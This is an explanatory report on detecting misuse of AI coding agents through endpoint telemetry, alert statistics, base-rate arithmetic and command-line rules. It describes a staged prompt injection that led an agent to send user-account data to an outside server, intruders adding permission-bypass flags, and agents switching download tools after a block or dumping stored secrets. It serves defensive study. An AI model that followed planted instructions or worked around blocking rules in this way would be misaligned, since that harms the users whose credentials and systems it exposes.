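# Telling legitimate AI-assisted administration from misuse: command lines, session baselines and contact with outside services

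## What is AI-assisted administration, and what can a defender see of it?

AI-assisted administration is authorised work on computers, servers or cloud accounts that a person delegates to an AI agent. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, are AI agents that work through a developer's shell and files. They also do much besides coding. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that Claude Code can run any command the user could run from a terminal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says an agent with access to its services can do jobs such as setting up private networks and configuring monitoring alarms.

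Intruders use agents too, and their agents run many of the same commands. Misuse here means agent activity that serves an intruder. Defenders have three main ways to tell it from authorised work. They can look for suspicious command lines, compare a session (the actions in one login or agent task) with a baseline of normal sessions, or watch which outside services the session contacts. All three depend on telemetry, the records defenders collect of processes, files, network connections and cloud calls.

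Suppose a web server starts returning errors, and an administrator asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent checks that the service is running and reads the last lines of its log, which show that the application cannot log in to its database. The agent then opens the configuration file that holds the database password and tests the connection. The administrator would have done much the same by hand, as would an intruder looking for the password.

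### The agent loop and the trace it leaves

The program around the model, which supplies its tools, runs its commands and returns the results, is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's harness works, and the other coding agents follow the same general scheme. For the failing server, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the administrator's request, along with its standing instructions and a list of the available tools. On the machine, this appears as a process with an encrypted connection to a model provider.
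2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance a shell command that prints the end of the server's log. The reply travels inside the encrypted connection and starts no process of its own.
3. The harness starts a shell, which runs the command. This step leaves the richest trace: a new process with a command line, a parent process, a user account and a start time, plus whatever files and connections the command opens.
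4. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends it back to the model. Network records show more traffic to the same provider. If the output included the database password, the password has now left the machine as well.

The cycle repeats until the model outputs no more tool calls. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded the loop at the level of the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel. Both work for Sysdig, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. They instrumented Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found the same pattern in all three. In one captured session they counted five passes through the loop in 10 seconds. Each pass started a fresh shell, which ran one command and exited, and between passes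 the agent called its model provider again. The developer saw a single response, but the session produced 64 execve events (execve is the Linux call that starts a program), several outbound connections and a process tree several levels deep. If all 64 belong to those five passes, that is about thirteen program starts for each command the model chose. One session cannot establish a typical rate, but it gives some idea of how much telemetry a short request can generate.

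A defender connects these short-lived shells to the agent through process ancestry, the chain of programs that started a given program. A shell that prints a log file means little by itself, but if its parent is Claude Code, it probably belongs to an agent task. The suspicious command may be several steps further down the chain. Elastic, another security company, describes a case on a Mac in which the processes directly under Claude Code were often shells and helper programs, so a trusted, vendor-signed program was at the top of a process tree whose lower levels resembled an intrusion.

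Finding the agent in that chain takes work. In Hernández and Lo Prete's tests, Claude Code ran as a bundled executable and Codex CLI as a standalone program with its own path. Gemini CLI ran as a script inside Node.js, an interpreter that many unrelated programs share. The researchers had to map each agent's installation before they could write reliable rules about it. A home-made agent has even fewer identifying features. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a Windows detector for unapproved agents, which is meant to catch agents that are just a short script calling a model. It combines several signals about the identity of the software and of the remote service, none of which would be enough alone.

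### Four sources of telemetry

Endpoint telemetry comes mostly from endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that records activity on a computer and alerts on or blocks suspicious behaviour. It covers process starts, command lines, process ancestry, file access and connections, but not the reason for any of them. *ADR* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in companies' agent systems, argues that without the reason, a defender can't tell an agent that is stealing credentials from one that is saving a configuration file. That seems too strong, because some actions are suspect whoever asked for them. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules to detect such actions. One raises an alert when any program outside an agent's own family of processes reads or writes in the folder where the agent keeps its access tokens.

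Endpoint collectors can also miss events outright. The collector in *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) lists running processes and open connections at intervals, so it has no record of a process that starts and ends between two snapshots. A coding agent's short-lived shells are especially easy to miss this way. Collectors that receive events from the kernel as they happen avoid most of this problem. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, and measured an average slowdown of 2.9% across three coding tasks. The median slowdown from *ExecWeave*'s snapshots ranged from 62.3% to 408.8% across three test workloads, but those were synthetic runs of file operations, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

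Network records give the time, destination and volume of each connection, and often the domain name that the machine looked up beforehand. They do not show the contents, because the traffic between an agent and its model provider is encrypted. Zheng and colleagues read that traffic, but only by placing probes in the encryption library on the agent's own machine, which is a form of endpoint monitoring. The destination is of limited use because the address at which Codex reaches its model is a setting, as Bolin explains, so the agent can use any server that offers the same interface. An agent also picks other destinations as it works. Familusi, Manning and colleagues argue in *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents* that nobody can list the legitimate ones in advance, and that package downloads, code uploads and calls to web services are the same channels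 that stolen data would use.

Cloud logs record requests to a cloud provider's services. Every entry in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, includes information about who made the request. These logs don't record commands that stay on a laptop or inside a server, so they might contain no trace of the configuration file in the running example. The name in the log is also weak evidence of whether a person or an agent made the request, because an agent normally uses the credentials of the person who started it. AWS marks requests that pass through the servers it operates for agents, but an agent that calls AWS from an ordinary shell command with the user's own keys bypasses those servers, so its requests aren't marked.

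The agent's own logs come closest to showing the reason for a command. Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result in a plain text file in the user's home folder, and it can export events with user and session identities to a central system. But Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that someone has to switch the export on, and that it redacts prompts and tool details by default. The agent's log also stops at the tool call, so if a command starts a second program that opens further files or connections, the log may not record them. Wong and Chen also point out that a logged command doesn't prove that the corresponding process ever ran.

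Defenders can join the agent's log to the endpoint telemetry to see each request alongside its effects. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes doing this by matching timestamps and machines. Wong and Chen consider timestamps alone unsafe when several agents or commands run at once, because the match can attribute one agent's actions to another. Their own program links a logged command to a process only if exactly one compatible process appears within a short window, three seconds at most by default. It can still link the wrong process if the collector missed the real one and a single other compatible process remains, an error Wong and Chen reproduced in their tests.

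### Four situations behind the same trace

If an EDR product alerts when a shell run by a coding agent opens the configuration file with the database password, the alert will probably carry the label "credential access". That label comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups techniques by what they achieve for an intruder, such as credential access, execution, persistence (staying on a machine after a restart) or command and control (the channel through which an intruder directs software on a victim's machine). An ATT&CK label therefore describes how an action could serve an attack, but does not show whether an attack is happening. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* found that coding agents set off rules in several of these categories. At least four situations could have caused the alert.

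The innocent one is authorised work: the administrator asked for a diagnosis, and the agent needed the file.

In another case, the agent belongs to the intruder. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, uses the term "agentic threat actor" for an operator who leaves the steps of an attack to an AI agent. She reports an intrusion from May 2026 that began with a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook. In under an hour, the attacker extracted credentials, used them to fetch a key for remote login, and copied out an internal database. Sysdig's researchers inferred that an agent was at work from the lack of pauses and stray comments among the commands. An intruder's harness may well run on the intruder's own computer, and the process ancestry on the victim's machine then leads back to the flawed application or a remote login. This helps a defender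 tell the intruder's agent from a legitimate one, but the advantage mostly disappears if the intruder installs a common coding agent on the victim's machine.

An intruder can also use an agent that is already installed. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) notes that existing research on local agents has mostly covered leaked credentials and this use of agents to run commands. Most coding agents have permission-bypass flags, which are start-up options that let the agent act without asking its user for approval. Hernández and Lo Prete observe that anyone who can influence how the agent starts, for instance by altering a shell shortcut or build configuration, can add such a flag, in which case the program, account and process ancestry are all genuine.

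Lastly, an agent with a legitimate user may follow instructions that an outsider planted in something it read. Current language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a comment in a file or a line in a software package's documentation can redirect the agent. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack by telling a coding agent to download and build a program whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. Their system recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model then classified the actions as inconsistent with the stated task. This is a good demonstration that a defender can assemble the evidence, but it covers only one staged attack, and the paper does not report how often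 the same analysis would flag a legitimate build.

The agent's own log, where the defender has it, separates these situations only in part:

| Situation | Who set the goal | What the agent's own log would probably hold |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised work | The administrator | A request that fits the actions |
| Intruder's own agent | The intruder | Nothing, if the harness runs elsewhere |
| Victim's agent, run by an intruder | The intruder, through the victim's account | A request that fits the actions |
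| Agent diverted by planted instructions | Whoever planted them | A request that does not fit the actions |

*ADR* proposes reconstructing each session from prompt to outcome and checking whether the agent's actions match what the user wanted. This is a sensible test for a diverted agent, but it should be much less useful against an intruder who types requests into the victim's agent, because the actions then match the requests. A mismatch is not conclusive either, since an agent can stray from its task by mistake. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a deviation from policy is not automatically an intrusion, and that detecting one does not establish intent.

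The central difficulty is that telemetry records actions, but a defender must know who authorised them to identify misuse. That authorisation often exists only in a work ticket or in the administrator's memory. Familusi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to identity. In most deployments, the agent has no identity of its own and signs in as its user, so every system it touches records its actions as that person's. An administrator, the administrator's agent and an intruder with the same credentials therefore appear in the logs under one name.

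## How often do legitimate agents set off intrusion alarms, and what does that cost?

In the example of the failing web server, an EDR product raised an alert because the administrator's agent opened a file with a password in it. The share of legitimate agent sessions that set off at least one such alarm would show how common they are. Sophos, Intezer and CrowdStrike all released figures on agent-triggered alarms in the summer of 2026, but none of them gave that share. Sophos counted machines, Intezer counted alerts, and CrowdStrike counted "detection leads", weaker signals that its analysts and software sift for possible intrusions. The figures still give a decent idea of which alarms go off and how few of them turn out to be attacks.

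### Which alarms go off

Sophos took seven days of telemetry from June 2026, recorded by its behavioural detection engine on Windows, and picked out the rule hits on processes that descended from an AI agent. It then sorted them by ATT&CK tactic. Some of its rules block the action, while others are silent, meaning that they record the action and let it proceed. The two sets of rules gave very different distributions:

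| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (hiding from security software) | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

The difference makes sense if Sophos reserves blocking for actions that are seldom innocent, such as decrypting saved passwords. The silent rules match weaker signs of intrusion, and Sophos attributes their hits to agents making network calls, starting child processes and writing command lines that overlap with intruders' techniques. So the 34.0% for command and control doesn't mean that a third of the agents contacted anything like an intruder's server.

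Sophos counted each machine once per category, however many times the rules fired on it, so a single agent that kept retrying a command could not dominate the totals. But the percentages are shares of the hits, and Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents without triggering a rule. The chart could look the same whether blocking rules had fired on 50 machines out of 100,000 or on 50,000 of them. The data also cover only one week of activity on Windows machines belonging to one company's customers. The Hacker News cautions that this is not a census of the industry, and Sophos calls the study a first-pass "signal dump".

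One rule accounted for 42.6% of credential-access blocks, more than any other. It fires when a program uses Windows' Data Protection API to decrypt credentials saved in a browser. Windows generally allows this for any program running under the user's account, including one run by an intruder. In the case Sophos shows, Claude Code was using a browser-control skill from GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. This started a chain of helper programs ending in PowerShell, a Windows command shell, which decrypted the browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign. The skill presumably needed the user's existing logins to visit websites as that user.

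Another credential case is harder to judge. Claude Code closed the running browser processes and started a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. A further command listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager, where Windows keeps saved logins. The user had started the agent with a permission-bypass flag. Sophos writes that this would be enough on its own to get one of its analysts on a call. It does not report what the user had asked for.

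In the startup-folder case, Cursor ran a PowerShell script that tried to write a second script into the Windows folder whose contents run when the user logs in. A Sophos rule blocked the write. Intruders use that folder to get their code running again after a restart. The file name referred to an application called EZConvert, so the developer may have wanted a home-made converter to start automatically, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm the intent.

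Sophos also has rules that block programs with a poor reputation, which mostly means programs that few other customers have run. These rules accounted for 4.1% of the blocking hits. None of the programs that Sophos examined appeared malicious. An agent that builds and runs new software is likely to trip these rules, because other customers haven't run that software yet.

Some alarms have even less basis. Fishbein (2026) reports in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* that the genuine, signed installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop set off a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected" at several companies. In another case, Codex started a PowerShell command that looked for a free port on the developer's own machine and launched a Python script from the project folder. An EDR product reported this as a possible reverse shell, a connection from a victim's machine that gives a remote intruder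 control of it.

### How many of the alerts are real

Fishbein works for Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, and her data come from the alerts of many corporate customers. Of roughly 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 (0.43%) were AI-related. The number of AI-related alerts grew by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. She gives the same figure for the growth in their share of all alerts, which can only be right if the total stayed about level. Elsewhere she puts the growth at 18-fold in six months. Both figures work out at 60 to 70% a month, so they may just cover different periods. Much of the growth probably comes from adoption, since more agents produce more alerts even if each session is no more likely to set one off.

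She sorted the AI-related alerts into three categories. The counts below follow from her percentages:

| Category | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that tripped a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with a permission-bypass flag | 5.8% | 4,200 |
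| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

Fishbein describes the fifteen or so real attacks as phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait. None involved a company's own agent, so Intezer confirmed no misuse among the alerts that agents triggered.

The split is only approximate, because the categories depend on judgement. For example, Fishbein counts as a real attack a case in which Cursor copied the memory of a running process with a known credential-theft technique. She thinks the agent was probably troubleshooting, which would make the alert a security risk by her own definitions. The count of attacks also includes only confirmed ones. If an intruder had typed requests into a developer's agent and the results resembled ordinary development, the alert would probably have been classed as noise. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that traces of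 attacks carried out with AI are often invisible in telemetry, so the true number of such attacks is likely higher than any vendor can show. Intezer also has a commercial interest in the result, because a company overwhelmed by noise has more reason to buy automated triage.

Intezer's own software had already handled these alerts, and its results give a rough idea of how hard they are to sort. It closed 81.7% without human review, escalated 5.4% (about 3,900) to an analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. It rated only 79.8% as benign, but Fishbein's later review classed 94.1% as noise, so at least 14% of the alerts, or around 10,000, must have been noise that the software rated suspicious or malicious. Its severity ratings were also poor. More than half of the "critical" verdicts came from one rule at one customer, where a developer's agent was unpacking files to set up a shell environment.

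Sophos' managed detection service found a much higher proportion of real attacks among the 86 cases it tagged for AI involvement between July 2025 and June 2026. On review, 34 were genuine adversarial activity, 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules, and 27 merely contained an AI-related keyword. Excluding the keyword matches, 58% of the cases were real attacks. This is compatible with Intezer's figure because a case is what remains after software and analysts have discarded most of the alerts, and because Sophos' category of adversarial activity is broader than misuse of agents (it includes malware that poses as AI software, for instance). The share of AI-related alarms that are real therefore ranges from a few in ten thousand to more than half, depending largely on how much filtering happens before the count.

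CrowdStrike's figures count detection leads, most of which are filtered out before customers receive an alert. CyberScoop's news story *CrowdStrike* reports that the company's threat-hunting team and systems triaged an average of 14 million leads a day and sent customers about 36,000 alerts over a year, or roughly one alert for every 140,000 leads. According to CrowdStrike (2026), agents now produce 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity does, which would mean that agents produce about 71% of the two groups' combined leads. In its press release, however, CrowdStrike states that agent-triggered leads *grew* at 2.5 times the rate of human-triggered ones, which leaves open which group is larger. The first reading seems more likely, because a CrowdStrike executive told reporters that agent-driven behaviours had surged past human ones, and Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint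 Behavior* (2026) also treats the figure as a ratio between the two, measured in the first quarter of 2026.

Agents most likely cause many mildly suspicious events, of the sort that Sophos' silent rules record, and far fewer formal alerts. This would explain how they could cause most of CrowdStrike's leads but only 0.43% of Intezer's alerts, since Intezer counts only alerts that other products have raised. The companies also have different customers, and Intezer's total includes alerts that no agent would plausibly set off, such as those about phishing emails.

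### Why rare attacks make most alerts false

Suppose a company has a good detector that judges whole sessions. Whether an analyst should believe one of its alerts depends on three quantities. The detection rate is the share of malicious sessions that set it off, the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that do, and the base rate is the share of all sessions that are malicious. Bayes' theorem combines them into the precision, the share of alerts that are true:

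precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

This formula divides the frequency of true alerts by the frequency of all alerts. Axelsson used it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) to argue that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. In the paper's introductory example, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

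As an invented example, suppose one of 10,000 agent sessions is malicious and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The expected number of true alerts is 0.95. The detector will also flag 1% of the 9,999 legitimate sessions, which is about 100. Its precision is 0.95 ÷ 100.94, or 0.94%, so an analyst would have to go through more than a hundred alerts, on average, to find one malicious session.

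Catching every malicious session would raise the detector's precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be true, the expected number of false alarms would have to fall to 0.95, the same as the expected number of true alerts. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.95 ÷ 9,999, or 0.0095%, which is about one in 10,500 legitimate sessions and about a hundred times lower than the detector's current rate.

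These results are very sensitive to the base rate, which nobody has measured for agent sessions. With the detection rate fixed at 95%, the calculation gives:

| Malicious sessions | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.00095% |

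The same detector could be useful in a company with an intruder already on several machines and nearly useless in a company with none. Its precision will also change over time. If the number of legitimate sessions grows eightfold, roughly the growth in Intezer's AI-related alerts, and the number of malicious ones stays at one, precision drops from 0.94% to 0.12% without any change in the detector. Axelsson expected something like this in 2000, reasoning that faster computers would produce more audit data while intrusions were unlikely to keep pace. Intruders now have agents as well, so malicious sessions may also multiply, but precision would rise only if they grew faster than legitimate ones.

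The calculation above assumes the detector makes one decision per session, but most EDR rules check single events, and an agent produces many of them. Hernández and Lo Prete's ten-second capture contained 64 program starts. If a rule checked each one separately and its errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per program start would flag 0.64% of such sessions. To stay below one false alarm in 10,500 sessions, the rule could misfire on only about one program start in 670,000. The real requirement is probably less strict because errors are not independent, as an agent that triggers a rule once tends to trigger it again on the same task. Still, a rule that raised a tolerable number of false alarms when people typed the commands can raise too many when agents run far more of them.

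Axelsson also worked at the level of events, imagining a site with a few dozen computers that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two-thirds of the alarms would be true. At one per 1,000, only 2% would be. In the published test results he compared with this scenario, all the anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal behaviour, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some detectors that matched known attacks came close to the required standard. Those tests are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence about current products, but the arithmetic still applies.

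Intezer's figures are at least consistent with it. If only confirmed attacks count as true positives, the precision of the AI-related alerts was 0.02%. We can't calculate a false-positive rate from that because Fishbein doesn't report how many agent sessions passed without an alert.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms most directly take up analysts' time, but measurements of that time for agent alerts are hard to find. As a rough estimate, if each of the hundred false alarms in the worked case took ten minutes to close, analysts would spend nearly 17 hours, or about two working days, to find at most one intruder. Automated triage reduces this work, but Intezer's software still passed about 3,900 AI-related alerts to people.

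Some investigations take far longer than ten minutes. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a Linux machine that intruders had already entered when the owner installed Huntress' monitoring software. The user had asked Codex to remove the threat, but Codex failed at first, and the analysts then had to separate the user's repair attempts from the intruders' activity. Counting false positives would miss this extra work, because the intrusion was real and the agent's legitimate activity was in the same telemetry.

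When a product blocks an action instead of reporting it, the user loses time as well. If the EDR product had stopped the administrator's agent from reading the configuration file, the agent could not have tested the database login, and the website would have stayed down for longer. I know of no figures on how much repair time companies lose this way, only individual complaints. *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that SentinelOne, an EDR product, treated Google's coding agent Antigravity as ransomware and quarantined it whenever it started. In *Windows Defender flags Codex computer-use helper as Trojan:Win32/ClickFix.DE!MTB*, on OpenAI's forum, a user describes checking whether the supposed trojan had run, scanning the machine, updating Codex and stopping its leftover processes. Both reports are unverified, but they suggest that a false alarm can take up a user's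 afternoon even if no analyst ever looks at it.

*Detecting Shadow AI* makes a similar distinction, arguing that a false positive in a report takes an analyst minutes to handle, whereas one that interrupts every software build loses users' trust within a day. Its detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge and never blocks. Many companies seem to share this caution. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a survey of 418 professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only 11% said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job.

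Low precision also makes analysts lose trust in the alarms. Axelsson thought a security officer would quickly learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. He inferred from studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. He noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, so the exact threshold is a guess, but it hardly matters in the worked case, where 99% of the alarms are false.

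A team that can't keep up with its alarms will look for some to switch off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. If a team instead exempts agents by name, so that a rule doesn't fire when Claude Code or Cursor appears in the process ancestry, the rule can't detect an intruder who works through one of those agents. The shortcut is tempting because it would remove most of the noise at once.

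DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* summarises Elastic's research on intrusions between April and September 2026, in which attackers ran commands through Claude Code on Windows and through the ChatGPT desktop application on Macs. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. They may have reached up to 5,000 users, and they tried to install a backdoor for lasting remote access. Detection rules that exempted everything Claude Code starts could have missed that backdoor.

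Nobody seems to have counted how many intrusions companies miss because they silenced alerts about agents. The closest figure is for alerts in general. According to Project Awesome, a directory of links, an Intezer study of 25 million alerts found that nearly 2% of low-severity endpoint alerts were genuine incidents. This is a second-hand summary of a vendor's claim, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number. If it is roughly right, discarding low-severity alerts means missing many real intrusions.

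A less drastic option is to find out why each noisy rule fires and narrow it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve as deep an analysis as true positives. In Fishbein's data on coding agents, between 77% and 99% of the alerts from the noisiest rules were benign, so a modest number of corrections might remove much of the load. This work takes skilled labour, and someone has to repeat it as the agents change.

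### Alerts that are right to fire whoever acted

Sophos holds that an alert on legitimate activity can still be correct, although this section has so far counted such alerts as false. It concludes that its browser-credential rule is "right to fire" on GStack, because a program that decrypts saved logins is dangerous whoever started it. It takes the same view of alerts on listing the contents of Credential Manager, writing to the startup folder and trying one built-in system tool after another to download a file.

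This argument is good when the action does harm even without an intruder. Fishbein describes an agent on a Mac that needed one access token and got it by writing every secret in the system's password store to a temporary file. While the file existed, any program able to read it could have taken all of them. In another case, an AI code editor started a tunnel service and opened a route from the public internet to the developer's machine. Both users were doing legitimate work, so an alert on either action would have been a false positive for misuse, but it would have correctly warned of an exposure.

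It is unclear how many alerts deserve this defence. The share would be 5.8% if we counted only those in Fishbein's category of security risk. Sophos would presumably put it higher, at least for alerts that block something, since more than half of those concerned credentials. The GStack case shows why the two views are hard to reconcile. Legitimate activity tripped an old rule, which is Fishbein's definition of noise, but it also exposed the user's logins, much like the password-store case that she classes as a risk. Without shared criteria, some of the gap between a vendor that sees mostly noise and one that stands by its rules is a difference in labelling.

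The defence doesn't cover every alert. A ransomware alert about a signed installer, for example, helps nobody. Other alerts flag something worth knowing about but misidentify it. One rule in Fishbein's data looks for ClickFix, a trick in which a fake prompt persuades a user to run a malicious command. Only 37% of its alerts were benign, by far the lowest share among the noisy rules, but the rule had actually detected coding agents started with a permission-bypass flag. An analyst who looks for a fake prompt will waste time and may close the alert without noticing the flag.

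Even a justified alert can go to the wrong person. Company policy determines whether developers may let an agent use their browser logins, and an intrusion analyst can't set that policy. If the company allows GStack, the analyst learns nothing new from repeated alerts about it. If it doesn't, the remedy is to remove the skill or to run the agent in an isolated environment without access to those logins, which Fishbein recommends anyway.

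The Hacker News says a company can narrow its execution rules for known agents, for instance by taking into account the agent's working folder or the reputation of a download site, but should keep its credential rules in force for everyone. This seems right to me, mainly because of an incident in the Elastic research. A command run through an AI application read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then extracted the saved passwords from the user's keychain, the same Mac password store that Fishbein's developer exposed by accident. A rule that detects keychain access would fire in both cases, but would miss both if it exempted AI applications.

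## What can scanning command lines catch, and where does it mislead?

Several of the alarms described so far came from rules that test the text of a command. When a program starts, the operating system or a monitoring tool can record its command line, which is the program's name and its arguments (the options and values that control what it does). For Windows, MITRE lists event 4688 in the system's own log and event 1 from Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, as sources of this record. A command-line rule compares each new record with a pattern and raises an alert if they match.

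### Fields, patterns and ancestry

Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* is a useful example because the company publishes the whole query. The rule matches when Claude Code starts with a permission-bypass flag such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` among its arguments. Claude Code can be identified by its file name, by a path inside one of the usual installation folders, or by a Node.js process whose arguments contain the name of its software package. Similar pairs of conditions cover Codex, Gemini CLI and two other agents. The rule runs every five minutes, so an alert can arrive after the agent has been working for a while.

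Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* has the same purpose but a cruder test. It searches Linux audit records for command lines that contain both "claude" and the flag anywhere in the text. An administrator who searched a file of notes about Claude for that flag could trigger it. Elastic's rule would not trigger, because the search program isn't Claude Code.

Checking more fields doesn't prevent every such mistake. Both rules treat `-y` as a bypass flag when it appears with Gemini CLI. But developers can also launch Gemini CLI through npx, a program that fetches and runs JavaScript packages, and npx has its own `-y` option, which only approves installing the package. As written, both rules would probably match a launch that uses this option, even though Gemini would still ask for approval before acting.

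Checking which process started a program lets a rule cover programs that are too common to alert on by themselves. Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* fires when a shell, a download tool or a Python interpreter starts, but only if its direct parent is a Node.js process whose command line includes the name of OpenClaw, another AI agent. The rule excludes four exact commands that list neighbouring devices on the local network, presumably because OpenClaw runs them routinely.

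Defenders can also use a program's ancestry to raise an alert's priority. Elastic (2026) publishes a rule that gives a critical rating to any endpoint alert in which the program or its direct parent is an AI coding tool. A later version of the rule, in Detection.FYI's *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant*, refers to the tool as one of the program's ancestors, which makes sense because coding agents often work through intermediate shells. The same version warns that builds, package installs and approved scripts can trigger the rule. This approach avoids the blind spot created by exempting everything an agent starts. But if most of those alerts are noise, as in Fishbein's data, the critical rating will soon stop helping defenders prioritize.

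### Built-in tools that download files

Several programs that come with Windows can download files from the internet, although that isn't their main purpose. Intruders favour these tools, often called living-off-the-land binaries, because they are already on the machine and security software trusts them. A rule can detect such downloads using only the program's name and its download option. People rarely download files this way in everyday work, so the combination used to be a fairly strong sign of an intruder.

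In Sophos' June 2026 telemetry, Codex was trying to download and run a Python installer. It started certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates, with an option that fetches a file from a web address, and a rule in Sophos' product blocked the command. A second later Codex tried again with a different output path, and the same rule blocked it. About ten minutes after that, Codex made several more attempts with certutil and then, within three seconds, switched to bitsadmin, a Windows tool for managing background downloads. A separate rule blocked the bitsadmin command.

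Every command pointed to the genuine installer on python.org. The rules had identified the download method correctly, but the method is no longer strong evidence of who is using it. Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to distinguish an active intruder from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do this routinely. The second alert is therefore weaker confirmation of the first than it used to be.

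The web address is the best evidence here that a download is innocent, but it is only text in a request. A loose pattern for exempting well-known sites could accept a different address that contains the same words, and even a strict pattern doesn't establish which file arrived. It seems better to keep blocking these tools and give agents an approved way to install software. The user would still get Python, and the rule would remain useful against intruders.

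### Text that looks obfuscated

Obfuscation means writing a command so that people and text-matching rules have trouble recognising it. For instance, a command can assemble a suspicious word from fragments as it runs, so a rule that searches the command line for the whole word won't find it. Rule writers therefore look for signs of obfuscation instead.

Sophos added a command-line rule more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell that used a particular string-formatting technique. AI agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, which began to trigger the rule. Formatting text is an ordinary part of programming, so the rule probably worked only because few people put that kind of code directly on a command line. Sophos has narrowed the rule to reduce these false positives. It doesn't report how often the rule misfired, or whether the narrower version still catches all the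 attacks the original caught.

A customer of Rapid7, another security company, describes a similar false positive in more detail in a forum post, *FP*. Claude Code was checking which Python interpreters a Windows 11 machine had. It started PowerShell with one long command that got version numbers from two Python launchers, used the pattern `python*` to list every program whose name began with "python", saved the current folder's name in a temporary file and exited.

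Rapid7's rule is meant to catch intruders who use a wildcard to look up a PowerShell command by part of its name, so that they can run it without spelling it out. The rule matched the text `python*` and raised a high-priority alert. Here the wildcard was only a search filter, a documented use of PowerShell's lookup command, and the results went into a table of names. The only Python programs the command ran were the two launchers, and only to get their version numbers. The customer also confirmed that the parent process was the genuine, signed Claude Code under the developer's own account, and found no outbound connection, encoded content or attempt to persist on the machine.

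### What an exception should require

The customer then wrote an exception that suppresses the rule for any command line containing `claude-pwd-ps-`. This is the start of the temporary file's name, and the post explains that Claude Code includes it in every PowerShell command it starts, to keep track of the current folder. One harmless lookup caused the false positive, but the exception stops the rule from flagging anything Claude Code runs through PowerShell, including a truly obfuscated command from an agent diverted by planted instructions. It also covers any other program that puts the same text in its command line.

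The customer considered also requiring the parent program's path to contain a folder named `claude-code`, but decided that the marker alone had been sufficient and "zero-risk in our environment so far". That is weak evidence, because the exception could have suppressed the very alert that might have revealed an intrusion. The exception applies to only one rule, though, and all of Rapid7's other rules still apply to these commands.

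Each further condition would rule out some of the activity that the marker lets through:

| What the exception requires | What it would still let through |
|---|---|
| The marker text | Any command that contains the text |
| The marker and the parent's path | Any program in a folder with the right name |
| The marker and a verified signature on the parent | Anything the genuine Claude Code runs, whoever directs it |
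| A verified signature and a command that only looks up interpreters | The harmless lookup |

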